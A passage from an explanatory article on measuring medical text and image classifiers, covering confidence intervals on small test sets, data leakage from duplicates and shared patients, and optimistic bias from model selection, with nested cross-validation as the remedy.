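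A confidence interval is easier to calculate for a single disease. In *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) use a proportion, F*, which is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms. They calculate a Wilson or exact interval for F* and convert both ends with the formula F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*). A disease with ten correct detections and no errors has an exact interval from 0.82 to 1. Dengue, with eight correct detections, two misses and four false alarms, has an F1 of 0.727 and an interval from 0.45 to 0.90. In *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026) instead calculate the probability of every possible F1 for yes-or-no classifiers. When a test has no false alarms, they count half of one, for much the same reason that Anglin adds invented cases.

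### How many cases an interval needs

André, Heitz and colleagues ran the largest study of these methods in medicine, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). For classification, they paired 12 tasks, such as grading eye disease or finding fluid around the lungs on an X-ray, with 19 trained models. For each of the 228 pairs, they fitted a smooth probability distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the truth, so they knew the true score. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets of each size from it, calculated intervals by several methods, and recorded the intervals' coverage and width.

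For a typical classification score, a confidence interval 0.1 wide required about 250 test cases. Balanced accuracy, another name for macro recall, required about 1,000 cases for an interval 0.05 wide. The percentile bootstrap reached about 94% coverage with some 50 cases for accuracy, but needed about three times as many for balanced accuracy. André and colleagues attribute the difference to macro averaging, which scores each class on that class's cases alone.

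Ahmed's interval for accuracy is only 0.054 wide with 240 cases, but this doesn't contradict the study, because scores near 1 vary less between test sets than middling scores do. An accuracy of 0.80 on 250 cases would have an interval about 0.1 wide, in line with the study's typical figure.

The factor of three probably doesn't apply to Symptom2Disease either. Most of the study's tasks had classes of unequal size, whereas with exactly ten test cases per disease, balanced accuracy equals accuracy. More importantly, André and colleagues examined tasks with only two to six classes, so their sample sizes can't simply be scaled up to a test with 24 or more diseases.

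André and colleagues also recommend the percentile bootstrap as the most robust method overall. Even with ten cases, its coverage for accuracy was 91%, far better than Anglin's 38%, probably because most of their models made more errors, so perfect test results were rarer. Anglin's result is more relevant for near-perfect classifiers.

### Cases that are not independent

All the intervals so far assume that the test cases are independent. Ten texts by one person may share the same phrases, and a model that classifies one of them correctly will probably classify the rest correctly too, so they provide less information than ten texts by ten people. In one of Anglin's simulations, between five and 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, and the classifier's performance varied moderately from person to person. An interval that ignored this variation contained the true value about 65% of the time.

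A huge test set can look more informative than it is when many of its cases come from the same people. Takahashi and colleagues illustrated their confidence interval formula with a program that identifies stages of sleep, tested on about 59,000 half-minute recordings. Its macro F1 was 0.805, with an interval from 0.801 to 0.809. But the recordings came from only 62 people, and the calculation treated each half-minute as an independent case. The interval is almost certainly too narrow to show how well the program would do on other sleepers.

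These intervals also exclude the uncertainty from retraining, because they describe one finished model. When Ahmed trained the random forest five times with different random starting points, its accuracy ranged from 95.00% to 97.08%, a difference of five test texts. The fine-tuned model was trained only once, so how much its accuracy would vary is unknown.

Anglin gives corrections that widen the interval when texts share an author, but they require knowing who wrote each text, which nobody has documented for Symptom2Disease. If a handful of people wrote all 1,200 descriptions, the 240 test texts could provide considerably less information than 240 independent cases would.

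## Test cases that repeat or resemble training cases

If one person wrote many of the Symptom2Disease descriptions, a random split would put some of that person's texts in the training set and others in the test set. A model could then classify some test texts correctly by recognising that person's phrasing. Links like this between training and test records are a form of leakage, and they inflate the score, whereas a small test set can raise or lower it. Collecting more test records with the same links would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

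### What a random split assumes

Developers shuffle records so that the training and test sets contain a similar mix of cases, but shuffling doesn't make the two sets independent. A held-out score is a fair estimate for new patients only if the test records differ from the training records about as much as new patients' records will. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) argues that, as a general rule, test data should relate to the training data in the same way that the clinic's data will.

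Suppose a record has one exact copy elsewhere in the dataset. If an 80/20 split puts the record in the test set, its copy has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. With two copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to about 96%, and with three, to about 99%. K-fold cross-validation tests each record on a model trained on all the other folds, so a single copy is in the training data about 80% of the time with five folds and 90% with ten. Averaging over folds reduces the effect of chance in any single split, but it doesn't correct for the duplicates, which affect every fold. Scores will also tend to be similar across folds, which makes an inflated average look reliable.

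A rough formula gives the size of the inflation. Let s be the share of test records that have a copy in the training set, and assume the model gets all of those right. If A is its accuracy on new records, then:

Reported accuracy = s + (1 − s) × A

If a model classifies every copied record correctly, a true accuracy of 0.80 would be reported as 0.90 when half the test records are copies. When 90% are copies, a true accuracy of 0.50 would be reported as 0.95. In most real leaks, though, the records only resemble each other, and models get some of them wrong.

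### Exact duplicates

A popular Kaggle table has 132 symptom columns, each holding a 1 if the symptom is present and a 0 if it isn't, and a column for the disease. Baselight's *Disease Prediction Using Machine Learning*, a listing of the table, gives 4,920 training rows and 42 test rows. There are 41 diseases, though the listing's description mentions 42. Each disease has 120 training rows and one test row, except for one disease that has two test rows.

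In *Why did my Disease Classification Model Achieve 99% Accuracy?* (2024), a developer describes training a decision tree on this table. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the symptoms until it reaches a disease. On an 80/20 split, its accuracy and F1 were both 99.90%. The developer suspected that the model had done well on one particular portion of the data and checked with 10-fold cross-validation. Accuracy rose to 99.98%, and both accuracies correspond to about one misclassified row.

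The developer then went back to the table and found that most of the symptom patterns were duplicates. Cross-validation could not have revealed the duplication. If a pattern occurs ten times and the rows are randomly divided into ten folds, the chance that all ten copies land in the same fold is about one in a billion, so the tree's training data almost always includes the pattern it is tested on.

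Duplication may not be the whole explanation. The developer also found that no two diseases share a pattern, so the table might be easy to classify even with each pattern listed once. Deleting the repeated rows and testing again would show whether it is. *A scalable solution for multi-symptom disease prediction and lifestyle recommendations* (Hussain, Al-jumaili and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates from a similar dataset of 4,920 records and 41 diseases before running five-fold cross-validation, which is the right order. The paper also presents its scores as benchmark results, not as evidence that the program can diagnose patients. Anyone who uses such a table should report how many distinct rows remain for each disease, because the width of a valid confidence interval depends on that number and not on 4,920.

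Duplicates also occur in recordings and images, where they are harder to see. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* reports that several neural networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers did not remove duplicates. The researchers recommend finding duplicates by hashing, which computes a short code from each recording's content, so that identical recordings get identical codes even if their file names differ.

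Hashing detects only exact copies of an image. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports that hashing found 12 repeated images among 2,000 brain scans but would have missed altered copies, neighbouring slices of the same brain and different images of the same patient.

### Near-duplicates from one template

Someone who compiles a symptom dataset by hand may start from a typical list for each disease and vary it, for example by adding a headache or dropping a cough. Removing exact duplicates leaves all these variants in the dataset.

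In *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation* (October 2026), Nushra, Turzo and colleagues measured how much overlap between training and test cases matters, using symptom records in Bangla. They removed 32 exact duplicates from 757 rows, leaving 725 profiles that covered 85 diseases, with 172 possible symptoms. They then split the profiles at random ten times, each time into 609 for training and 116 for testing, for a total of 1,160 test results.

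They counted how many symptoms separated each test profile from the nearest training profile. Of the 1,160 test profiles, 1,042 differed by one symptom and 14 were identical to a training profile, presumably because two diseases shared the same list. Together, these made up 91.0% of the test profiles. Only six differed by three or more symptoms. On average, profiles of the same disease differed from each other by 2.4 symptoms, and profiles of different diseases by about ten.

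The team then tried a method that involves no learning at all. It finds the training profile with the fewest differences and copies its label. This was right 95.17% of the time. The best real model, a form of naive Bayes, reached 97.50%. (Naive Bayes estimates how common each symptom is in each disease and picks the disease that makes the patient's list most probable.)

Nushra and colleagues built a harder test without such close matches. For each test profile, they removed every training profile of the same disease that was within one symptom of it. They kept a test profile only if at least one training profile of its disease remained, which left 113 test profiles per split.

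| Method | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, close neighbours removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest profile's label | 95.17% | 86.81% |
| Naive Bayes | 97.50% | 94.51% |
| Logistic regression | 97.41% | 93.19% |
| XGBoost | 95.52% | 87.26% |
| LightGBM | 95.26% | 87.35% |

XGBoost and LightGBM, which combine many small decision trees, beat copying by less than one percentage point on each test. A paper that reported only XGBoost's 95.52% would have seemed impressive, even though copying scored almost as high.

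Naive Bayes did better, and its lead over copying the nearest example's label grew from 2.3 points to 7.7 when the close neighbours were removed. It must therefore have learned something about each disease beyond the information in the nearest example. So high similarity between test and training records doesn't prove that a model is only copying labels from similar cases.

The three points that naive Bayes lost don't cleanly measure inflation, though. The harder test removed between 96 and 99 training profiles, about one in six, and models tend to do worse with less data. Removing the same number of profiles at random from the same diseases would have separated the two effects, but the team doesn't report such a comparison. The harder test also left close neighbours with the wrong disease in the training set, so a test profile could lose its helpful neighbours and keep its misleading ones.

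The figures don't apply directly to a balanced dataset like Symptom2Disease either. The Bangla diseases have between two and 41 profiles each, and the results on the harder test are accuracies, which give more weight to common diseases. The 116 test profiles in each split cover 85 diseases, so at least 54 diseases have only one test profile.

Resemblance between test and training cases inflates a score only if future patients will be less like the training records than the test records were. Two people with dengue may well report the same symptoms, and a classifier should benefit when they do. For this dataset, inflation seems likely, because Nushra and colleagues describe the records as curated profiles, not accounts of actual patients, and real patients forget symptoms. In a separate experiment on one split, the team kept each listed symptom with a probability of only 30%, and the accuracy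 of naive Bayes dropped to 41.2%. When they instead added about three false symptoms per profile, its accuracy was 89.6%.

Repeating the random split did not reveal any of this. Over the ten splits, naive Bayes accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, because every split divided the same clusters of similar profiles between the training and test sets. Cross-validation folds would also have divided these clusters.

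### Altered copies made before the split

Developers often use augmentation, which means enlarging a small dataset with altered copies of its records. This is harmless if they split the data first and copy only the training records, and it can improve accuracy. When Nushra and colleagues made 50 altered profiles per disease, by dropping a few symptoms and occasionally adding one, XGBoost's accuracy on real test profiles rose from 77.41% to 95.52%. But if developers make the copies before the split, versions of the same record end up in both the training and test sets.

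In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (November 2026), Boulila, Varone and colleagues audited 262,276 Reddit texts labeled as anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation. The labels come mostly from the forum where a post appeared, not from a doctor. Only 149,195 of the texts were original posts. The rest were copies with some words deleted or replaced by synonyms, made to bring the smaller categories up to a target size. Schizophrenia had 500 original posts and 34,500 copies.

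The team split the texts at random and checked the 26,228 test texts for links to the training set in two ways. The first, text matching, cuts each text into overlapping runs of five words and flags two texts if they share at least 80% of their runs. It flagged 29.1% of the test texts. The second traces each copy back to its original and treats an original and its copies as one family. By that count, 50.2% of the test texts had a relative in the training set. These included every schizophrenia text but no suicidal-ideation texts, which nobody had copied. Of the test texts that text matching did not flag, 30.0% had a relative in the training set.

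Text matching misses many reworded copies because changing one word alters several of the word sequences it compares. A 100-word text has 96 five-word sequences, and replacing one word in the middle changes five of them. After two well-separated replacements, the original and the copy share 86 of the 106 distinct sequences in the two texts, or 81%, and the check flags them. After three, they share 81 of 111, or 73%, and the check misses the copy.

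The family links are partly guesswork, because the dataset doesn't record which post each copy came from. Boulila and colleagues assumed that each copy came from the most similar original in the same category. Some links may be wrong, but the overall result can hardly depend on them. A schizophrenia family has about 70 members on average, and a random split would almost never keep all 69 relatives of a test case out of the training set. In five-fold cross-validation, each fold would contain about 14 members of such a family, and the model tested on them would have been trained on the other 56.

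The team fixed the problem by splitting the original posts first, then adding copies of training posts to the training set only. In the new split, text matching flagged 0.4% of test posts. Boulila and colleagues report that F1 for schizophrenia is close to 1 when copies of its 500 posts are in both the training and test sets, and between 0.62 and 0.77 when they aren't. The lower scores are uncertain by about 0.08 either way because only 75 schizophrenia posts remained for testing.

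Boulila and colleagues also cite an earlier study, Hammad and Rababah's *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* (2026), in which the macro F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 after a similar correction. The study used long Reddit posts from six mental-health forums. In the conventional procedure, a developer cuts each post into chunks, duplicates chunks from the rarer classes until all classes are the same size, and then splits the chunks at random into training and test sets. Chunks of one post, and exact copies of one chunk, can therefore be in both sets. Hammad and Rababah compared this with splitting whole posts first and duplicating only training chunks.

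| Model | Macro F1, split last | Macro F1, split first |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 |
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 |

Only XGBoost showed the well-known drop; logistic regression lost less than 0.03. Hammad and Rababah write that all the models had nearly perfect scores under the conventional procedure, but their table contradicts this. XGBoost was probably better at memorising individual chunks, so it gained more when they reappeared in the test set. The leak also exaggerated XGBoost's lead over logistic regression, which was 0.27 before the correction and 0.01 after it.

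Both studies copied cases to even out the class sizes. A balanced dataset may have the same number of cases per disease because someone collected them that way or because someone copied the rare ones, and readers should check which. The order of steps also matters for Labbaf Khaniki and colleagues' version of Symptom2Disease. If they paraphrased the texts by translating them into German and back before splitting the data, a test text could have its paraphrase in the training set.

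*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports the same problem in a public set of brain-tumour scans whose description said it was free of duplicates. The paper's original software linked 757 of the 1,600 test images to a training image. An extended version that also recognised mirrored and rotated copies linked 1,269, or 79%. One group of linked images consisted of 83 processed versions of a single slice. All 329 test images that the paper considered clean showed a tumour, so they could not be used to measure whether a classifier recognises a tumour-free scan.

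### Several records of one patient

Records with different content can still be linked because they come from the same patient. A phone may record the same person walking hundreds of times, and a hospital may hold ten scans of one brain. If a developer splits the data by record, most patients will be in both the training and test sets.

Saeb and colleagues explain the danger with an invented example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings. A classifier tested on people who were not in its training data will get the slow healthy walker and the fast patient wrong, so its accuracy is about 50%. If the data are split by record instead, the training set includes other recordings of everyone in the test set. The classifier can then learn that whoever walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second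 is healthy, and it scores 100% by identifying the four people without learning anything useful about Parkinson's disease. Cross-validation by record gives the same 100%, since each person has recordings in nearly every fold.

The gap was also large in real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise activities from 10,299 short phone-sensor recordings of 30 people walking, sitting, standing, lying down, or going up or down stairs. When they split the data by record, the error rate was about 2%, even with only two people in the dataset. When they split it by person, the error rate started at 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30 people and 30 folds. Identity alone couldn't predict the activity, because everyone did all six. Splitting by record apparently lowered the error because the model had been trained on other recordings of how the same person walks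 or sits.

In a simulation, the team could also compare both estimates with the true error on new people. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by record gave one that was far too low. The gap narrowed but remained as they increased the number of people from four to 32.

The mistake was common at the time. Of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes, 28 split by record. Their median error was 5.60%, compared with 13.00% for papers that split by person. One would expect splitting by record to lower the measured error, but the papers dealt with different diseases and devices, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

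Max Little disputes this remedy in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), which presents the views of two reviewers of the paper and a reply from Saeb's team. He argues that recordings from one person can cluster together and still be statistically independent, in which case a split by record breaks no assumption. Leaving out a whole person, he argues, means testing on data unlike the training data. The model may then do badly because its training data lacked part of the pattern, so the higher error could be too pessimistic. Little also thinks the real fault is confounding, which a different split cannot fix. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, for example, a model can score well by detecting age, even if no person appears in both the training and test sets.

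Gaël Varoquaux argues that a program's intended use should determine how it is tested. A program meant for new patients should be tested on new people. One that follows a known patient over time may train on that patient's past data, but should be tested on later measurements. To check whether a program works at other hospitals, researchers should keep whole hospitals out of the training data and test on those. Saeb's team agrees, and adds that splitting the data by record, which can put the same person in both the training and test sets, could let one "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

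For a diagnostic classifier, Varoquaux's argument for splitting by person seems decisive. Little objects that the left-out person differs from the training data, but so does the next patient at the clinic. Little is right, though, that a split by person leaves other confounders in place and can give very uncertain results when there are few people. Little also makes a good practical suggestion, which is to run both kinds of split and treat a large gap between the results as a sign that the model is recognising individuals.

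*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes a more direct check, which reassigns the diagnoses at random among the people while keeping all of one person's records under the same label. The new labels are unrelated to the condition, so a model that still predicts them better than chance must be recognising people. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied this check to movement recordings and confirmed the problem when the data were split by record. It also trained classifiers to identify which child had made a movement, and these were right every time.

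The effect can also be small. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), letting the same authors appear in both training and test data raised F1 by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 89.34% to about 90%. The effect depends on the data and the model, so one has to measure it rather than subtract a fixed amount from every score that comes from a split by record.

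### What a strong word-count baseline shows

On Symptom2Disease, word-counting models got 237 of 240 test texts right, and a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters got 229. A word-counting model does well whenever each disease has its own vocabulary, which can happen without any copying, so Ahmed's result doesn't show that the test texts are near-copies of training texts.

Silvery scales are a typical sign of psoriasis, so a word-count model that gives the word "silvery" a heavy weight is using a medically sensible clue. If real patients with psoriasis use the word too, the clue will keep working. But if one writer produced all 50 psoriasis texts by rephrasing a short list of signs, the word would be much more common in the dataset than in patients' own descriptions. The model would get the same high score, even though the clue seldom appears in practice.

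Either way, a more sophisticated model can barely improve on a high word-count score, so every paper on a small text dataset should include a word-count baseline.

Copying the label of the nearest training record shows instead how much of the score a developer could get by lookup. The two baselines are most useful together with a test like the one for the Bangla profiles. Ahmed has published the split, so anyone could measure how close each of the 240 test texts is to its nearest training text, remove the closest training texts and retrain the word-counting models. It would be reasonable to suspect templates if copying did nearly as well as those models, and if removing close neighbours made the models much worse but removing equally many random texts did not. If the models did about as well without the close neighbours, distinctive vocabulary would be the better explanation.

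Leakage can inflate the scores of even simple word-counting models. In Hammad and Rababah's experiment, leaked chunks raised the linear support vector machine's score by 0.20. The same kind of model was one of the two that scored 98.75% on Symptom2Disease.

### An audit of the split

Developers can look for all these links before they train a model, and readers can check whether a paper says they did. The steps need to come in this order:

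1. **Remove exact duplicates.** Compare the content of records, not their file names, and ignore the disease labels while doing so. Otherwise a record that appears under two diseases will slip through, as happened with some of the Bangla profiles and brain scans. Then count the distinct records left for each disease.

2. **Measure the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour.** For lists of symptoms, this can be the number of differences. For numerical data, *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* uses a simple rule: two patients are near-duplicates if no measurement differs by more than 5% of its standard deviation. Image comparisons should include mirrored and rotated versions. For texts, shared runs of words catch light edits, and a language model's measure of similarity can catch some heavier ones. It is worth reading a few dozen of the closest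 pairs, since no threshold can tell whether two similar records have a common source or just describe similar patients.

3. **Group records by patient and origin.** Everything from one patient belongs in one group, and so does everything derived from one original text or image. If a record links two groups, merge them. When there are several levels, as in *Colon Tumor Discrimination Combining Independent Endoscopic Probe-Based Raman Spectroscopy*, where each patient had several biopsies and each biopsy several measurements, the highest level is the safest. Some datasets lack the necessary information. Boulila and colleagues had no author names and therefore couldn't rule out that one person's posts were in both sets, and they say so. With Symptom2Disease, similarity between texts is the only clue to who wrote what.

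4. **Split the groups.** Each group goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, and in cross-validation entirely into one fold. The same applies to any folds inside the training set. A few lines of code can confirm that no patient or original record is on both sides. It also helps to copy the nearest training record's label for each test record and report how often that is right, next to the model's own score.

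5. **Augment the training records, and only those.** This includes duplicating cases of rare diseases to balance the classes. In cross-validation, a copy must stay in the same fold as its original, and every record used for testing should be an original.

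## Tuning, model choice and cross-validation

A developer can remove every duplicate, split the data by patient, and still report a score that is too high. Suppose the developer trains several models on the same 960 texts, tests them all on the same 240, and publishes the best result. Although none of the models has learned from a test text, the developer has used the test texts to choose among them. Part of the winner's lead is probably luck on those texts, and that part won't carry over to new patients.

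Luck on a small test set can go either way, but choosing the highest of several scores favours the ones that are too high.

### The best of twenty

Imagine 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 0.90 and make their errors independently. On 240 test cases, the standard error of each score is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 240), or 0.019. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so:

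Expected best score = 0.90 + 1.87 × 0.019 = 0.936

With 60 test cases the standard error doubles, and the same formula gives 0.972. Both figures are slightly too high, because an accuracy can't go above 1 and its distribution is lopsided. Exact calculation gives these averages:

| Models tried, each with a true accuracy of 0.90 | Best score on 240 cases | Best score on 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
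| 5 | 0.922 | 0.943 |
| 20 | 0.934 | 0.965 |
| 100 | 0.945 | 0.982 |

Picking the model with the best test score inflates that score by fewer points when the models are more accurate, but it can remove a larger share of the measured errors. If 20 independent models each have a true accuracy of 0.97, the best score among them on 240 cases averages 0.988. That is an average of fewer than three errors, while the same model would average about seven on 240 new cases.

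Real models gain less than this because they tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the gain, and the best of 20 models would then score about 0.917 on 240 cases. The scores of two versions of the same network, saved an hour apart, may be much more highly correlated.

Using the winning model is fine, since it is as good as any of the others, but reporting the score that got it selected is a mistake. A second test on new cases would bring the average back to 0.90.

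Developers often choose between versions of a model without thinking of it as a contest. They try a few learning rates, several random starting points or different ways of cleaning the text, and look at the test score each time. A paper may then describe only the final version, so readers can't tell how many versions the developers tried.

Ahmed discloses one such choice, keeping the version of the large model that scored highest on the test texts, and warns that this makes the result somewhat optimistic. It probably made no difference here, because the last two of the five training passes gave the same accuracy, so keeping the final version would have given the same score. Any bias would also have favoured the large model, which still scored lower than the word-counting models.

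The random forest better illustrates how a choice could have mattered. Ahmed reports 96.67% as the main result, but the best of the model's five random starting points reached 97.08%. Publishing only that run would have raised the reported result by 0.4 percentage points.

Varying the analysis can have a much larger effect on small datasets. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) used brain scans to predict whether a volunteer was looking at a face or a place. Varoquaux swapped the labels in every other scanning session, so that the scans should no longer predict them and the true accuracy should be 50%. Almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and image smoothing then gave cross-validated accuracies between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. On subsets of four sessions, some reached 71%. A researcher with only four sessions could have picked one of those combinations,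 described it accurately, and still published a false finding.

The same selection can happen between papers. Many teams have published scores on Symptom2Disease, so the highest is the best of many even if each team tested only one model. Readers who compare papers to find the state of the art therefore pick the score most likely to be inflated by luck.

### Choosing features on all the data

Medical datasets can have far more features (the inputs to a model) than patients. Developers often keep only the features that seem to separate the diseases. If they choose those features before they split the data, they have already used the test patients' diagnoses.

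Suppose a dataset has 20 patients, ten with dengue and ten with typhoid, and 1,000 yes-or-no symptoms filled in by coin toss. Each symptom has a 0.6% chance of matching the diagnosis (yes for dengue and no for typhoid) in at least 16 of the 20 patients, so about six of the 1,000 will. If a developer selects those six and then sets aside four patients for testing, the selected symptoms will match the diagnosis in at least 80% of the test patients, on average, because the developer used all 20 patients to select them. If the developer sets aside the four patients first and selects symptoms using the other 16, the match rate in the test patients will average 50%, as expected from coin tosses.

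Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, measured the effect on ten public datasets from radiomics, which turns each medical scan into hundreds or thousands of numbers. One dataset had 100 prostate cancer cases and 7,105 features, and the task was to separate more aggressive tumours from less aggressive ones. The best model's accuracy was 81% when features were selected inside each cross-validation fold and 98% when they were selected on all the data first, with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

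Even the 81% is probably a little high, since Demircioğlu picked the best of many models under each procedure. The size of the effect varied a lot across the ten datasets and tended to be larger when there were fewer cases per feature. In the one dataset with more cases than features (262 cases and 117 features), accuracy was 63.4% with the wrong order and 63.7% with the right one.

The most systematic test comes from Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*. They generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases, split evenly between two classes, with 50 features of random noise, so no model can do better than 50% on new cases. They then selected features, tuned a classifier and estimated its accuracy under five validation schemes, repeating the process 50 times at each sample size. They did this with two programs, a complex one based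 on a support vector machine and a simpler one based on logistic regression.

| Scheme | Feature selection used | Tuning used | Estimated accuracy, where 50% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | Training cases | Training cases | About 50% at every size |
| Nested cross-validation | Training cases | Training cases | About 50% at every size |
| Partly nested, tuning pooled | Training cases | All cases | Slightly above 50%, mostly for the complex program |
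| Partly nested, selection pooled | All cases | Training cases | Clearly above 50% at every size |
| "K-fold" | All cases | All cases | Well above 50%, still too high at 1,000 cases |

When only the tuning used all the cases, the complex program's estimates were significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes, and the simpler program's at 2%. Selecting features on all the cases caused most of the bias. Vabalas and colleagues point out that this result depends on the programs' heavy reliance on feature selection, and that tuning could matter more in other setups. In another experiment with 100 cases, a finer grid of settings increased the bias for the support vector machine but not for logistic regression.

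They also tried data with a real difference between the classes. Under the sound schemes, accuracy rose with the number of cases and levelled off at about 77% with roughly 700 cases. Under the scheme with pooled selection and tuning, scores of 100% were common with fewer than 60 cases. A perfect score on a small dataset can therefore come from a classifier that would misclassify at least one in five new cases.

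Vabalas and colleagues call the worst scheme K-fold cross-validation, which is misleading because the problem comes from steps taken before the split into folds. K-fold cross-validation has no selection bias if the developer repeats every step inside each training part and doesn't use the resulting score to choose anything.

Other steps besides feature selection also belong inside each cross-validation fold. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, a review, warns against running several of them on the full dataset, including filters that drop features with little variation and principal component analysis, which compresses many features into a few. Those two steps ignore the diagnoses, so they usually inflate scores less than ranking features by how well they predict the disease. Scaling every measurement to a common range is similar. But repeating such steps in each fold takes little effort, and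 a developer who does so doesn't have to show which ones are harmless. For word-counting models, this means computing how rare each word is from the training texts alone.

### Why small studies report higher scores

Vabalas and colleagues also reviewed 55 studies, published up to April 2019, that used machine learning to tell autistic people from others. Half had 80 participants or fewer. Reported accuracy was lower in studies with more participants, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Among the brain-imaging studies alone, the correlation was −0.64.

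More data should make a classifier better, as it did in the simulation with a real difference between classes. Pooled selection may be what outweighs that benefit, since it inflates results most in small studies. It also seems to have been common. Vabalas and colleagues cite an earlier survey of brain-imaging studies, most of which had selected features outside the cross-validation.

Publication bias would produce the same pattern even if every team validated its model properly. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.70 will score 0.80 or more in about 16% of tests on 30 people, but almost never in tests on 300. If disappointing results go unpublished, the small studies that do get published will mostly be those that scored high by chance. Varoquaux found a similar decline in several reviews of brain-imaging research, and thinks that large random errors combined with selective publication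 could explain it.

The third possibility is that the small studies' scores are partly real. A team that recruits 40 people at one clinic, with one scanner and strict entry criteria, has an easier task than a team that combines 1,000 people from a dozen clinics. Accuracy would then fall in larger studies because their patients are more varied. Varoquaux takes this seriously but notes that very few studies have run the same analysis on both kinds of sample. One that did, on autism, got better predictions by pooling data from several sites.

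A correlation across 55 studies can't separate these explanations, and all three probably contribute. It would be useful to look only at studies that kept every step inside the folds, because the decline should nearly vanish among them if pooled selection is the main cause. Whichever explanation holds, someone deciding whether to trust a classifier faces much the same problem, because the high score is either wrong or right only for a narrow group of patients.

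### Nested cross-validation, step by step

The simplest protection is a test set that nobody looks at until the model is final. Ahmed could have held back some of the 960 training texts to choose between versions of the model, and used the 240 test texts once at the end. This would have left fewer texts for training.

Nested cross-validation avoids most of that waste by using each record for both purposes at different times. It has an inner loop that chooses the model and an outer loop that grades it. With the 1,200 texts of Symptom2Disease, it could work like this:

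1. Divide the texts into five outer folds of 240, with ten per disease in each, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 960 texts into five inner folds of 192. For each candidate combination of features, model and settings, train on 768 texts and test on the remaining 192. Do this five times, so that each inner fold is the test set once, and average the scores.
3. Take the candidate with the best average and train it again on all 960 texts, repeating any feature selection and scaling.
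4. Test this model once on the 240 texts set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer folds, then compute macro F1 from all 1,200 answers.

Linked records must stay together in both loops.

Nested cross-validation requires training many models. With 20 candidates, each of the five outer folds needs 100 inner models and one retrained model, for a total of 505. This is manageable for word-counting models that train in seconds. For a model that takes 35 minutes to train, it would take about 12 days on one graphics card, and a single untouched test set may be the better choice.

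The inner loop may well select a different candidate in each of the five outer folds. The score measures the whole procedure, including model selection, rather than any single model. To get a model for use, the developer runs the inner loop once more on all 1,200 texts and trains the selected candidate on all of them. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces this idea to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who distinguished between cross-validation for choosing a model and for assessing one. Many papers still report the score from the choosing stage as the model's performance.

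Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how far a tuned classifier's cross-validated accuracy can exceed its true accuracy. They simulated 40 patients with 6,000 random gene measurements each, divided into two classes of 20 that did not differ. They selected features inside the folds and used all the cases only for tuning. The cross-validated accuracy of the best setting averaged 62.2% for one type of classifier and 58.3% for another, although chance accuracy was 50%. In more than a fifth of the simulated datasets, the score was over 20 points too high.

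They also give an argument for why this has to happen. Suppose a developer tries K equally good settings, and each score is as likely to be too high as too low. If the scores are independent, the chance that the best score is too high is 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 99.9% for ten settings.

Cross-validation also overstated F1 on real scans when it was used to choose the model. *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2026) used 32 radiomics datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and held out half of each. On the other half, five-fold cross-validation compared many combinations of feature selection, classifier and settings, with feature selection inside the folds. The winning combination's F1 averaged 0.734 in cross-validation but 0.649 on the held-out half. Nested cross-validation gave an estimate of 0.637, slightly below the held-out score.

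Shuffling the data into new folds five times and averaging the results reduced the overestimate from 0.084 to 0.044, presumably because chance differences between the averaged scores had less effect on the selection. Using ten folds instead of five increased the overestimate slightly.

Some researchers think nested cross-validation is usually not worth the extra effort. Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. Ordinary cross-validation selected an algorithm about as good as nested cross-validation did, as long as the algorithms had few settings to tune. Their finding concerns only the choice of algorithm, and they accept that the selected algorithm's score is biased. Demircioğlu repeated the comparison on 110 of their datasets, most of which have more cases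 than features, and found that ordinary cross-validation overestimated F1 by only about 0.02.

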